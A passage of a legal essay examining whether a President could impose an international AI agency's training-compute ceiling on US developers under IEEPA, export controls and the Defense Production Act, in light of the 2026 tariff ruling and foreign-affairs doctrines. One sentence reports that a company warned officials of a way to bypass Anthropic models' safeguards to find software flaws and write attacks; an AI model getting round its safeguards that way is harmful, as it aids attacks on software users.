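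IEEPA does not mention tariffs, so the government relied on the President's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On February 20, 2026, the Court ruled against the tariffs by six votes to three. Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts that decided the case. They reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that when Congress lets a President impose tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and usually limits the rate or the duration. The government could not name another statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. Its reading would also have made IEEPA partly unconstitutional, because "regulate" applies to exports too, which the Constitution bars the government from taxing.

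Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in also relying on the major questions doctrine. The three pointed out that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the statute's half century, and that far more money was at stake than in any earlier case. They also refused to make an exception for emergencies. Such an exception would let a President usually avoid the doctrine by declaring an emergency. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago.

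Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine was unnecessary because ordinary interpretation led to the same result. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented and would have upheld the tariffs, partly because they would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs.

### Is the doctrine weaker now?

Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that the doctrine may matter less in future than it has seemed to. He observes that Kagan's reasons were essentially the same as Roberts's, and that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided the case differently without the doctrine. Barrett wrote that the version she supports is just ordinary statutory interpretation, and Levin considers her support "nominal at best" now.

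Gorsuch drew a different lesson after reviewing the opinions in which Kagan and other Justices had dissented from major questions rulings. In *West Virginia*, for example, Kagan had argued that EPA's mandate was expansive and came with "no ifs, ands, or buts". Gorsuch thought IEEPA was just as broad, because it is a major emergency statute and lets the President block imports altogether, which is more drastic than taxing them. In his view, a judge who read IEEPA the way Kagan had read the Clean Air Act would have upheld the tariffs. He took this as a sign that the doctrine's critics could not easily explain their votes against the tariffs without it.

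Levin calls this an odd criticism, since judges regularly read one broad statute more generously than another when the context differs. He seems right. Congress has long used the word "duty" when it means a tariff, and a judge can notice that the word is missing without relying on a special doctrine.

His prediction is less convincing. All six Justices who formed the majority in *West Virginia* are still on the Court. Three of them voted to uphold the tariffs, but they regarded that case as one about foreign affairs and have not renounced the doctrine for domestic regulation. Lower courts must still follow *West Virginia*. The major questions part of *Learning Resources* had only three votes, so it added little binding law and left existing precedent in place.

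The split gives a developer two possible ways to win. Some Justices would demand clear authorization, and others might decide that the statute, read normally, does not cover the order. Whether a normal reading covers the order depends a good deal on which statute the President cites.

### What the emergency statute covers

IEEPA is the most tempting of these statutes because its language is broad. The President may "regulate", "prevent or prohibit" a long list of dealings in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", including its "use", "transfer" and "exportation". The sale of a model to a customer in France easily qualifies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Treasury Department already uses IEEPA to stop American companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia.

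An order to stop a training run would fit the statute's verbs better than the tariffs did. The majority in *Learning Resources* held that taxing is different in kind from the powers Congress listed. Stopping a run is not different in kind, because it prohibits the use of some chips, and the statute lists both "prohibit" and "use". This is probably a President's best textual argument, and it might interest Kagan and the two Justices who joined her, since their objection to the tariffs was about what the words mean.

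IEEPA's foreign-interest requirement is hard to meet when an American company trains a model on its own chips in Texas. The government could look for a foreign shareholder or a foreign customer who had paid in advance. But almost every large American company has foreign shareholders. If that were enough, a President who declared an emergency could manage most of the economy, and courts would be reluctant to read the statute that way even without the major questions doctrine. In *Learning Resources* the majority described IEEPA's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A company that trains a model at home is not obviously in either group during the training run.

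The threat must also come mainly from outside the United States, and the order must "deal with" it. If the President fears American models, the threat is domestic. The President might instead argue that the danger comes from training runs in other countries, and that those countries will stop only if American developers stop too. That is a serious argument, because most arms control works this way. But a court would have to accept a long chain of reasoning, in which the government restrains an American company to obtain restraint from other countries.

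Congress also barred Presidents from using IEEPA to control "informational materials". An American company has argued in court that a language model and its answers fall within that exception. The argument is stronger against a ban on distributing a model than against a ban on training one, because a training run that has barely begun has produced little information to protect.

### Export controls and the June letter

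The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main statute behind US controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It covers the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items (an in-country transfer is one within a foreign country). Commerce Department regulations also treat one kind of domestic release as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If a company in California releases controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the release counts as an export to China.

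In June 2026 the Trump administration used these controls against AI models for the first time. Earlier that month, on June 2, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a plan for government experts to examine the most capable models for national security risks up to 30 days before release, according to CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The arrangement was voluntary, and Section 3(c) of the order, quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A commentary in Just Security argued that Trump could not have made the review compulsory without either an existing statute, which the order did not cite, or a new one.

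Ten days later the administration did cite an existing statute. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to export or transfer its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied to every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another company had reportedly warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reported that Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor and common to other models.

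Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos. The administration lifted the ban on both models at the start of July, after what CEPA called "several weeks of uncertainty".

The voluntary review went ahead. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". The label reasonably describes the pressure on companies, since a developer who has watched the government remove a competitor's product from the market will probably not treat a request as optional. But this pressure creates no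 rule that a court could enforce against a developer who refuses.

### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick cited two authorities. One is a section of ECRA that permits "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce inform a company by letter that it needs a license where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but there was no precedent for a worldwide requirement that covered ordinary users in countries like Canada as well as Russian intelligence officers.

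The harder issue was whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are probably technology, and sending them abroad is plainly an export. But a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had taken the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on Commerce's website.

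The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay in Harvard Law Review has a good answer, which is that engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone that version as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing software a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a model one.

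Not everyone thought the letter unlawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also suggested that an individual answer from a model could be controlled technology if it helps someone build a controlled item. That theory could justify controlling instructions for making a weapon, but not a whole model, because most of a model's answers have nothing to do with weapons.

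Legion LegalTech, a litigation software startup and Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that the letter went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the statute governing agency procedure allow, and asked for a preliminary injunction, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. The end of the ban removed most of the suit's urgency, but it need not have ended the case. In *West Virginia*, the government argued that the dispute was over because EPA did not intend to enforce the old rule. The Court decided the case anyway, because an agency that voluntarily stops doing something may start again.

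Even if a court reached the merits, Legion's case might not be a major questions case. The letter affected two models from one company for less than three weeks. A court could rule for Legion simply by deciding what "release" means.

Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon has limited relevance because it concerned what the Pentagon chose to buy. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures against the company illegal and baseless, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for keeping Anthropic's models out of its supply chain, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported. The second ruling suggests that some judges will defer to the executive about security risks, but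 the power to refuse to buy a model does not include the power to stop a company from training one.

### Where export controls stop

ECRA gives the President little direct power over training inside the United States. Commerce could require a license before a foreign engineer worked with a controlled model's weights, and could forbid the developer to send the weights abroad. But American employees who train a model in Texas and keep it there have not exported anything.

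Commerce can also tell a company that it needs a license for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. A President might invoke this power against a model that could help someone design a pathogen. That would be a stretch, because a general-purpose model is not a weapons program. The argument would also cover only models with some evidence of that danger, while the example agency's ceiling applies to every run above 10^27 operations, including one for weather prediction.

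The June letter showed that export controls can affect Americans indirectly. If Commerce refused export licenses for any model trained above the agency's ceiling, a developer would lose its foreign customers and perhaps some of its staff. If it could not separate foreign users from American ones, it might lose its American customers too. Many companies would accept the ceiling to avoid these losses. But a developer could still train the model and use it internally. That is a serious gap if the agency thinks a model may be dangerous even before its release.

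Under *U.S. Telecom*, Commerce would also have to make each licensing decision itself rather than simply apply the international agency's decisions, because ECRA contains no obvious reference to an international AI regulator.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies inside the country. Title I lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for the national defense and require companies to give priority to contracts that serve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* describes the Act as a tool that several administrations have used to increase the supply of goods. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

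If the President took a hundred thousand chips from a commercial training run and assigned them to a military project, the word "allocate" would cover it fairly well. A ceiling on training runs doesn't assign the chips to anyone, because the developer may use them for anything except a run above the ceiling, or leave them idle. Government lawyers could argue that a power to allocate facilities includes a power to withhold them, and that stopping a dangerous model promotes the national defense. But Congress wrote the Act to strengthen American industry, and it would be strange to read it as letting the President restrict an American industry at the request of other governments.

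The one precedent for using the Act on AI is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which relied on it to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The precedent supports using the Act to gather information, since developers had to disclose their runs but did not need permission for them. A future President could perhaps use the Act again to collect the figures that the example agency needs, and leave Congress to set the ceiling.

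A President can use the Act's first title only while a renewal is in force, because Congress had extended most of the Act only to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the Act for five years but make the first title harder to use by adding conditions on the power to set priorities and allocate.

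### The President orders developers to obey

Suppose a President signs an executive agreement to join the example agency, declares an emergency, and issues an order citing all three statutes. The order forbids any company in the United States to train a model with more than 10^27 operations unless the agency has licensed the run. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^27 operations challenges the order in court.

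Its lawyers would start with the money. In the major questions part of *Learning Resources*, Roberts compared the tariffs with three earlier cases:

| Case | Power the government claimed | Sum that Roberts cited |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Halting evictions | Nearly $50 billion |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Shifting electricity away from coal | Billions in compliance costs |
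| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Canceling student debt | $430 billion |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | Imposing tariffs | $4 trillion off the deficit, and trade deals worth up to $15 trillion |

The largest American technology companies together spend several hundred billion dollars a year on data centers, much of it for AI. That is well above the amount at stake in the eviction case and in the same range as the amount in the student debt case. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because a rule limiting AI would not cost the industry everything it invests. A developer barred from training a larger model could still use its data center to run the models it has.

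The cost of a single run may be a better guide. At a rental price of two dollars an hour per H100 chip, the developer's run would cost about $1.7 billion with every chip working at full speed, and probably more than twice that in practice. Blocking a few runs would tie up or divert several billion dollars, before counting any revenue from the models, and billions were enough in *West Virginia*. A court would consider the whole power that the President was claiming, including the agency's power to lower the ceiling, even though the government could argue that hardly anyone trains models this large.

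The order would be politically significant. Members of Congress disagree about whether to ban superintelligence, regulate it or leave companies alone, and the Trump administration has rejected an international regulator outright. A President who joined one by executive agreement would be settling that dispute without Congress.

The developer would also argue that the power is new, because nobody has used IEEPA, ECRA or the Defense Production Act to cap training computation in the United States. This argument is weaker than it was in the tariff case. Earlier Presidents faced trade deficits and chose not to use IEEPA against them, which suggests they did not think they could, but a President in 1985 had no reason to limit training runs. The closest comparisons, Biden's reporting rule and the June letter, are recent, and neither required permission to train.

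The next sign, the obscurity of the provision, would help the government somewhat, because IEEPA is a central statute that Presidents invoke regularly. The provision in *West Virginia* was so obscure that a senator involved in amending the Clean Air Act had called it "never-used". But IEEPA's regular use did not save the tariffs, because Presidents had invoked it for sanctions and not for taxes. They have not invoked it to regulate domestic research either.

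The Court in *West Virginia* also gave weight to Congress's refusal to enact a similar program. Congress has not clearly refused here. Several AI bills are pending, including the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes as an attempt to make the administration's review of models more accountable. Another, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. An unpassed bill is evidence only of what its sponsors think, and sponsors sometimes want to confirm a power that an agency already has, so Mayer Brown goes too far in reading this one as the legislature's judgment that Commerce needs more authority. Still, the pending bills make it harder to argue that Congress settled the matter in 1950, 1977 or 2018.

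The President might have had a stronger argument from expertise if Commerce had set the ceiling, since its staff know a good deal about chips and dangerous technology. But under the order, the members of the example agency set it. If they cut it to 10^25 operations over American objections, the President's order would make the new figure binding in domestic law. Roberts objected to tariffs of "unlimited amount, duration, and scope". The three statutes likewise put no limit on how low the ceiling could go, and the President would not even choose the figure.

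Most of the signs point the same way, so Roberts, Gorsuch and probably Barrett would require clear authorization. The President lacks it, because none of the three statutes mentions training, computation or an international regulator, and combining them does not make the authorization clear. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would be harder to predict, because they tend to read broad grants of power generously and an order to stop a training run is much closer than a tariff to the actions IEEPA names. But they would still have to find a foreign interest in the developer's chips. The developer would win unless they found such an interest, or unless two of the six Justices who rejected the tariffs joined the three who would have upheld them.

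A President could implement a weaker version of the agreement. Commerce could restrict exports of models trained above the ceiling, deciding each case itself. If Congress had renewed the Defense Production Act, the President could also require developers to report their largest runs. The developer planning a run of 3 × 10^27 operations would then have to disclose it and might lose its foreign customers. But it could still finish the run, because no US court would enforce the ceiling the President had promised other countries.

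## Do the limits loosen in foreign affairs?

A President who ordered developers to obey the example agency could also point out in court that the order carries out an agreement with other governments. The Supreme Court has long let Congress delegate more freely in foreign affairs than at home. If the justices saw the case as one about foreign affairs, they might relax the nondelegation doctrine and not apply the major questions doctrine at all. But they disagree about when to do either, and almost everything they have written on the subject concerns power that Congress gave to the President, who is a very different recipient from an international body.

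### Guns for Bolivia

The looser approach comes mainly from *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Bolivia and Paraguay were at war, and Congress had let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to both if he found that a ban "may contribute to the reestablishment of peace". He had to consult other governments in the Americas first. Roosevelt imposed the ban, and prosecutors accused Curtiss-Wright of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given away its legislative power. It had some reason for hope, because the Court had struck down two delegations the year before.

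Justice George Sutherland, writing for the Court, was willing to assume that the delegation would have been invalid in a purely domestic matter, but he upheld it. To succeed abroad, he wrote, Congress must often allow the President "a degree of discretion and freedom from statutory restriction" that would be unacceptable at home. The President negotiates with other countries and has confidential information that Congress lacks. Sutherland also thought that the United States acquired the same powers over foreign affairs as other countries when it became a nation, and that these powers did not depend on the list in the Constitution.

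Scholars have attacked that theory since the 1940s. Curtis Bradley defends a limited version of it in *Sovereign Power Constitutionalism* (2025). The Constitution has no clause on acquiring territory or controlling immigration, for example, and courts have often filled such gaps by presuming that the United States has the powers international law attributes to any nation. Countries routinely join international organizations, so a lawyer for the example agency could use this presumption to show that the United States may join one, but not to show that Congress may let the organization make rules for companies in California. Bradley thinks the presumption is compatible with constitutional limits and that it does not favor the President over Congress.

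Gorsuch reads *Curtiss-Wright* more narrowly. In his opinion in the 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources*, he pointed to the limits in the arms statute. It covered one class of goods and two countries. Congress had chosen the policy, which was peace between them, and Roosevelt could act only after making a finding and consulting other governments. On this reading, the case shows only that Congress may give the President a limited power over arms sales. Gorsuch's account fits the result better than it fits Sutherland's opinion, since Sutherland chose not to rely on those limits. But it still gives good reason not to use one sentence from 1936 to defend a much larger delegation.

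The other standard citation is *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965). The State Department had barred Americans from traveling to Cuba without special permission, and it refused permission to Louis Zemel, who wanted to go as a tourist. The Court upheld the refusal even though the passport statute contained very little guidance, explaining that in foreign affairs Congress has to "paint with a brush broader" than it uses at home. But even the precedents most favorable to delegation leave some limit in place. The Court in *Zemel* warned that a statute cannot give the executive complete freedom merely because it concerns foreign relations, and it read the passport statute in light of the department's past practice.

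### Kavanaugh's exception

Neither case involved the major questions doctrine, which the Court had not yet named. Kavanaugh discussed the doctrine in 2025, in a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about telephone subsidies. He reasoned that the doctrine is partly a guess about what Congress meant, and that the guess would usually be wrong in national security and foreign policy. In his view, Congress generally wants the President to have flexibility to protect the country, and writes broad statutes for that reason. The case did not depend on this point.

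The foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine mattered a great deal in *Learning Resources*, where the US Supreme Court rejected the President's tariffs. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, gave a second reason for the exception. He argued that the major questions doctrine exists partly to support the nondelegation doctrine, which has less force in foreign affairs, and that it would be odd for the supporting rule to be stricter than the rule it supports. He also pointed out that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute.

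Both of his main examples had large consequences for Americans. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the government was holding an American citizen who had taken up arms with the Taliban. After the September 11 attacks, Congress had authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. Although Congress did not mention detention, the Court found the detention authorized because armies have always detained enemy fighters. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), President Reagan had suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran as part of the settlement that freed the hostages in Tehran. The Court upheld the suspension even though it found that the emergency statute, IEEPA, did not authorize it.

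Kavanaugh describes his approach as reading foreign affairs statutes as written, without a presumption against the President. That describes *Hamdi* fairly well but fits *Dames & Moore* poorly, because there the Court upheld the President's action after concluding that the statutory text did not cover it. A government lawyer who relied on *Dames & Moore* would be asking for something more generous than a neutral reading.

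Kavanaugh accepts that a nondelegation doctrine applies in foreign affairs but thinks it is more flexible there. He also expects Congress to protect itself, because either house can refuse to fund a President who abuses a broad power.

### Roberts and Gorsuch

Roberts, joined by Gorsuch and Barrett, refused to make an exception for tariffs. He agreed that the President has some independent power over foreign affairs and that Congress may want to give him flexibility, quoting Kavanaugh's telephone opinion on both points. But the government had admitted that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. The Constitution gave that power to Congress alone, even though the framers knew that tariffs affect other countries. Roberts therefore would not expect Congress to give that power away in vague language.

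Roberts limited the point to tariffs and did not say whether it applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs." An order about computer chips or training runs is not a tax, so he has not taken a position on either.

Gorsuch would relax both doctrines where a statute overlaps with independent presidential power. Such overlap occurs in military affairs, where Congress raises armies and the President commands them, and in foreign commerce, which Congress regulates while the President negotiates treaties. Where the President acts entirely on his own constitutional authority, the major questions doctrine does not apply, because Congress has delegated nothing. Where he relies only on a statute, as with tariffs, the doctrine applies as usual.

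Gorsuch can explain Kavanaugh's examples with this test. Once Congress authorized force, the detention in *Hamdi* fell partly under the President's command of the armed forces. In *Dames & Moore*, the Court relied partly on the President's own power to settle claims against foreign governments by executive agreement.

Gorsuch objects to Kavanaugh's exception because almost anything can have a foreign purpose. *West Virginia v. EPA* concerned climate change, which no country can stop alone, and the eviction and vaccine cases grew out of a global pandemic. The Court applied the major questions doctrine in all of them. Gorsuch also imagined a President reading a loosely worded statute as permission to borrow and spend at will. If the President could use the money to influence allies or enemies, Kavanaugh's exception would seem to apply.

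Kavanaugh answered that judges have never agreed on what "inherent" or "independent" presidential power means, so a test based on those words would be chaotic. He has a point, and scholars still argue about whether the President has any foreign affairs powers beyond those the Constitution lists. But most of the uncertainty is about borderline cases. Nobody seriously thinks the President may license private software companies without a statute, so Gorsuch's test would be easier than Kavanaugh's to apply to the example agency's main powers.

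### Thomas and the privilege of importing

Thomas joined Kavanaugh's opinion and added his own theory, which is the loosest of the four in some respects and the strictest in others. He thinks the nondelegation doctrine protects only what he calls core legislative power, which is the power to make rules that set the conditions on which the government may take a person's life, liberty or property.

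Thomas finds the limit in Article I, which gives legislative power to Congress, and in the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. English lawyers had understood due process to mean that the king could not punish people under rules of his own making. In 1611, Chief Justice Edward Coke held that King James could not make it an offense to put up new buildings in London. Thomas concludes that only the legislature may make such rules, and that Congress cannot pass the task to anyone, even in a clearly worded statute.

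Congress may delegate its other powers. Thomas notes that many of them, such as raising armies and regulating foreign trade, once belonged to the English crown. In his view, importing goods is a privilege that the government may grant on conditions, not a right. Early Congresses acted consistently with this view. In 1794 Congress let President Washington bar all ships, including American ones, from leaving American ports whenever Congress was not in session and he thought public safety required it. A year later it let him permit exports of cannon and other arms that a statute otherwise prohibited, a power quite close to modern export licensing.

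Law students and bloggers have raised the idea too. Silverberg (2021) had already suggested that the nondelegation doctrine might not reach foreign commerce, as one way to reconcile *Curtiss-Wright* with the intelligible principle test. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, sided with Kavanaugh on the major questions doctrine three days after the tariff ruling. It also suggested that Congress might be free to delegate former royal powers, though the writer wanted to think more about it.

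Gorsuch was not persuaded that the limits on delegation apply only to powers affecting private rights. Article I lists Congress's powers without sorting them into two kinds, and Madison and Hamilton both described some of those powers as legislative even though they had nothing to do with private rights. In 1798 four members of the House objected on delegation grounds to a bill letting the President raise an army of up to 10,000 men. The bill passed, but none of its supporters argued that the objection was irrelevant to armies. Gorsuch also doubted that the colonists who threw tea into Boston Harbor had considered import duties a royal privilege.

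He also argued, without relying on history, that even if Congress may give a power away completely, a judge still has to decide whether it has done so. Thomas's theory could therefore defeat a nondelegation challenge to a vague trade statute without settling what the statute means.

### Nine justices and no majority

None of these views has five votes. Three justices applied the major questions doctrine to the tariffs, and three would have exempted every foreign affairs statute from it. The other three, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, have never accepted the doctrine, and they rejected the tariffs without relying on it.

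When no opinion commands a majority, lower courts usually look for the narrowest ground that supports the result. In the tariff case, that ground is the reading of IEEPA that six justices shared, which leaves the foreign affairs question unsettled. Kavanaugh added his three votes to Kagan's three and counted a different group of six who would not apply the major questions doctrine in a foreign affairs case. He concluded that the question was at least open.

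His count is correct, but a President should not take much comfort from it, since three of those six voted against the tariffs anyway.

### One article for both sides

Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both relied on *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2024), by Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, a former head of the Justice Department office that advises the President on law. Bradley and Goldsmith argue against a general foreign affairs exception to the nondelegation doctrine. They would relax the doctrine only where a statute relates to power the President holds independently of Congress, which is essentially Gorsuch's test.

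They call a qualifying authorization "redundant" if it permits something the President could do anyway, and "unlocking" if it lets him use powers he already holds, as a vote to use military force does. They reviewed a number of broad statutes and found that independent presidential power could justify some of them but not all. IEEPA was one of the difficult cases, as Gorsuch noted, because the President has no obvious power of his own over ordinary trade.

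On the major questions doctrine, Bradley and Goldsmith were closer to Kavanaugh. They expected it to threaten foreign affairs statutes less than other scholars feared, partly because Congress has written such statutes broadly for so long that judges should expect broad wording. Goldsmith also thought a lower court had reasoned badly when it used the doctrine against the tariffs, according to *A Disagreement about the Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, a reply to him. The two opinions can therefore quote the same article without misrepresenting it, because one is mostly about what power the Constitution allows Congress to delegate and the other is mostly about what power Congress probably meant to delegate.

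In *Major Questions About International Agreements*, Oona Hathaway and Kristen Eichensehr ask what would happen to US international commitments if courts applied the nondelegation and major questions doctrines strictly. Presidents make many agreements under authority from Congress and carry them out under other statutes, so a strict ruling could invalidate either the agreement or the means of carrying it out.

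They argue that courts should treat these delegations differently from domestic ones, for three main reasons:

- Congress cannot specify the outcome of a negotiation in advance, because the other side has a say in it.
- A ruling against an agreement already in force might put the United States in breach of international law and make other countries less willing to deal with it.
- The Supreme Court itself has long treated foreign relations as special.

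The first reason is the strongest. If Congress told the President to join an AI agency only if its ceiling were exactly 10^27 operations, and China insisted on half that, the talks would fail. A court should consider this need for room to negotiate when it judges how precise the statute had to be. The second reason is weaker, because the Court accepted such a breach in *Medellín* when it declined to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice. It also applies to every agreement, including any that is unconstitutional.

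### Does this help an international body?

Hathaway and Eichensehr are writing about delegations to the executive branch, in which the President negotiates the agreement and an American department carries it out. The example agency, by contrast, could vote to lower its ceiling without any American official agreeing to the new number. Congress can also take as long as it wants to set boundaries before the United States joins, and could make joining conditional on a range from 10^26 to 10^28. The need for flexibility in negotiations justifies a broad mandate to negotiate, but it is a much weaker justification for giving the resulting body open-ended power.

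Most of the other reasons for loosening the limits also do not apply to the example agency. Sutherland stressed the President's role in negotiations and his access to confidential information. The agency might know more than the President about foreign data centers, but it would not represent the United States. Kavanaugh thinks Congress wants to give the President flexibility to protect Americans, but it is hard to infer that Congress would want to give the same flexibility to thirty governments, most of which have no duty to protect Americans. His assurance that Congress controls the money is also less convincing here, because other countries would pay much of the agency's budget.

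Under Gorsuch's test, it is even clearer that the limits do not loosen, because the Constitution gives an international body no power for a statute to overlap with. The President would have a strong claim to decide how the American delegate votes, but that is only one vote in thirty.

Thomas would probably object to giving power to an international agency even where he thinks the power is not legislative. His theory does look more promising in one respect, because it depends on the kind of power and not on who receives it. If nobody has a right to import goods, an importer loses no right when a foreign official sets the terms. But his historical argument is that Congress could return former royal powers to the President, the nearest American equivalent of the king. And in the Amtrak case in 2015, he wrote that the Constitution divides the federal government's powers among Congress, the President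 and the courts, so a private body can exercise none of them. An international agency is not private, but it is also outside those three branches.

The early trade statutes are one of two better precedents for the agency in this field. In 1815 Congress agreed to drop certain extra charges on foreign ships and goods whenever the President was satisfied that another country had dropped its own. A foreign legislature's vote could therefore change what an importer paid in New York. But Congress had fixed both outcomes in advance, and the President confirmed what the other country had done. Congress could copy this by writing two ceilings into a statute, with the lower one taking effect when the President finds that China has adopted it.

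The other is *Dames & Moore*, which is probably the most useful case for the agency's defenders. The hostage settlement, which President Carter's administration reached and President Reagan carried out, suspended lawsuits against Iran and sent many of the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. American judges were a minority on the tribunal, and its awards were final. Americans with those claims thus lost access to their own courts and had to accept the decisions of an international body, under an executive agreement that no statute had specifically authorized.

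The arrangement upheld in Dames & Moore v. Regan still differs considerably from a requirement to get an international body's license to train an AI model. The claims were against a foreign government, and Presidents had been settling such claims for most of the country's history. The tribunal decided who owed money for past events and did not regulate the conduct of anyone in the United States. The justices also emphasized several times that they were deciding only the case before them. Roberts repeated that caution in 2026 when he declined to apply the decision to tariffs.

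### Chips, training runs and military AI

The four positions lead to different results for different powers, so suppose the example agency has two powers besides licensing training runs by private companies. It can decide which countries may receive advanced AI chips, and it can send inspectors to check whether a member's armed forces are training models above the ceiling.

In the first four rows of the table, the agency makes a recommendation and the President, relying on a broadly worded statute, decides whether to follow it. In the last row, the agency's decision takes effect by itself.

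| | Controlling chip exports | Licensing training inside the United States | Inspecting military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavanaugh | Broad wording is enough | Uncertain, because the conduct is domestic | Broad wording is enough |
| Roberts | Open, so clear wording is safer | Probably needs clear wording | Open, but the President's own power helps |
| Gorsuch | Needs clear wording if the power is extraordinary | Needs clear wording and strict limits | Relaxed, because the President commands the armed forces |
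| Thomas | Congress may delegate it | Congress may not delegate the rules, even clearly | Congress may delegate it at government sites |
| If the agency has the final word | The foreign affairs cases give limited help | They give almost no help | It may also interfere with the President's command |

Chip export controls are the easiest of the three to defend. Most of the old cases were about foreign trade, and a President who withholds chips is using American economic strength to influence people abroad. Even Gorsuch might not object. He would apply the usual rules, since he quotes a scholar who denies that the President has any power of his own to regulate foreign commerce. But the export control statute, ECRA, expressly covers exports, so the President would have the clear wording Gorsuch wants if the controls stayed within familiar bounds. *The National Security Consequences of the Major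 Questions Doctrine* shows why many lawyers hope for this result. Much of the conflict between countries is now economic, and US sanctions rest on extremely broad statutes that a strict court could easily weaken.

A license to train a model in Texas is different because it regulates domestic activity. A Harvard Law Review note, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), observes that administrations traditionally used the domestic economy to put pressure on foreigners, but recent ones have also cited foreign threats as a reason to restructure the domestic economy. A national licensing scheme for AI would fit the newer pattern well.

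This makes Kavanaugh hard to predict. The government could argue that a scheme to carry out an international agreement is plainly about foreign affairs, and that *Hamdi* involved the detention of an American in the United States. But he defended the tariffs partly on the ground that they did not apply to goods made in America. He also joined the majority in *West Virginia*, so he evidently does not think that addressing a global problem is enough to make a domestic rule a matter of foreign affairs. A statute that Congress passed to carry out the AI agreement would have a better chance with him than the Defense Production Act, which is about American industry.

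Thomas might be even less likely to side with the President. A developer uses its own chips on its own land, and would face fines or prison if it trained without a license. A licensing rule therefore sets the conditions on which the government may take property or liberty, and Thomas would want Congress to make such a rule itself. He would probably object even if Congress gave the power to a federal agency, however clearly it did so. The three justices who voted to uphold the tariffs might therefore not all vote to uphold a ceiling on training.

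The power to inspect military AI is the most sensitive, but in some ways the simplest to defend. The President commands the armed forces and, as the Court recognized in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), has his own authority to control access to national security information. He may hardly need a statute to let foreign inspectors into a Pentagon data center, unless Congress has restricted the particular secrets they would see. The inspection also deprives no private person of property or liberty. If the Pentagon rents its computers from a private company, however, that company has its own right to object to a search.

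The President's independent power makes the inspections easy to defend only while he agrees to them. Suppose a statute gave the agency's inspectors a right to enter military sites, and a later President refused to admit them during a war. The same power would then be the main argument against the inspections. His lawyers would say that Congress had taken part of his military command and given it to foreign officials.

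## Would a treaty avoid the problem?

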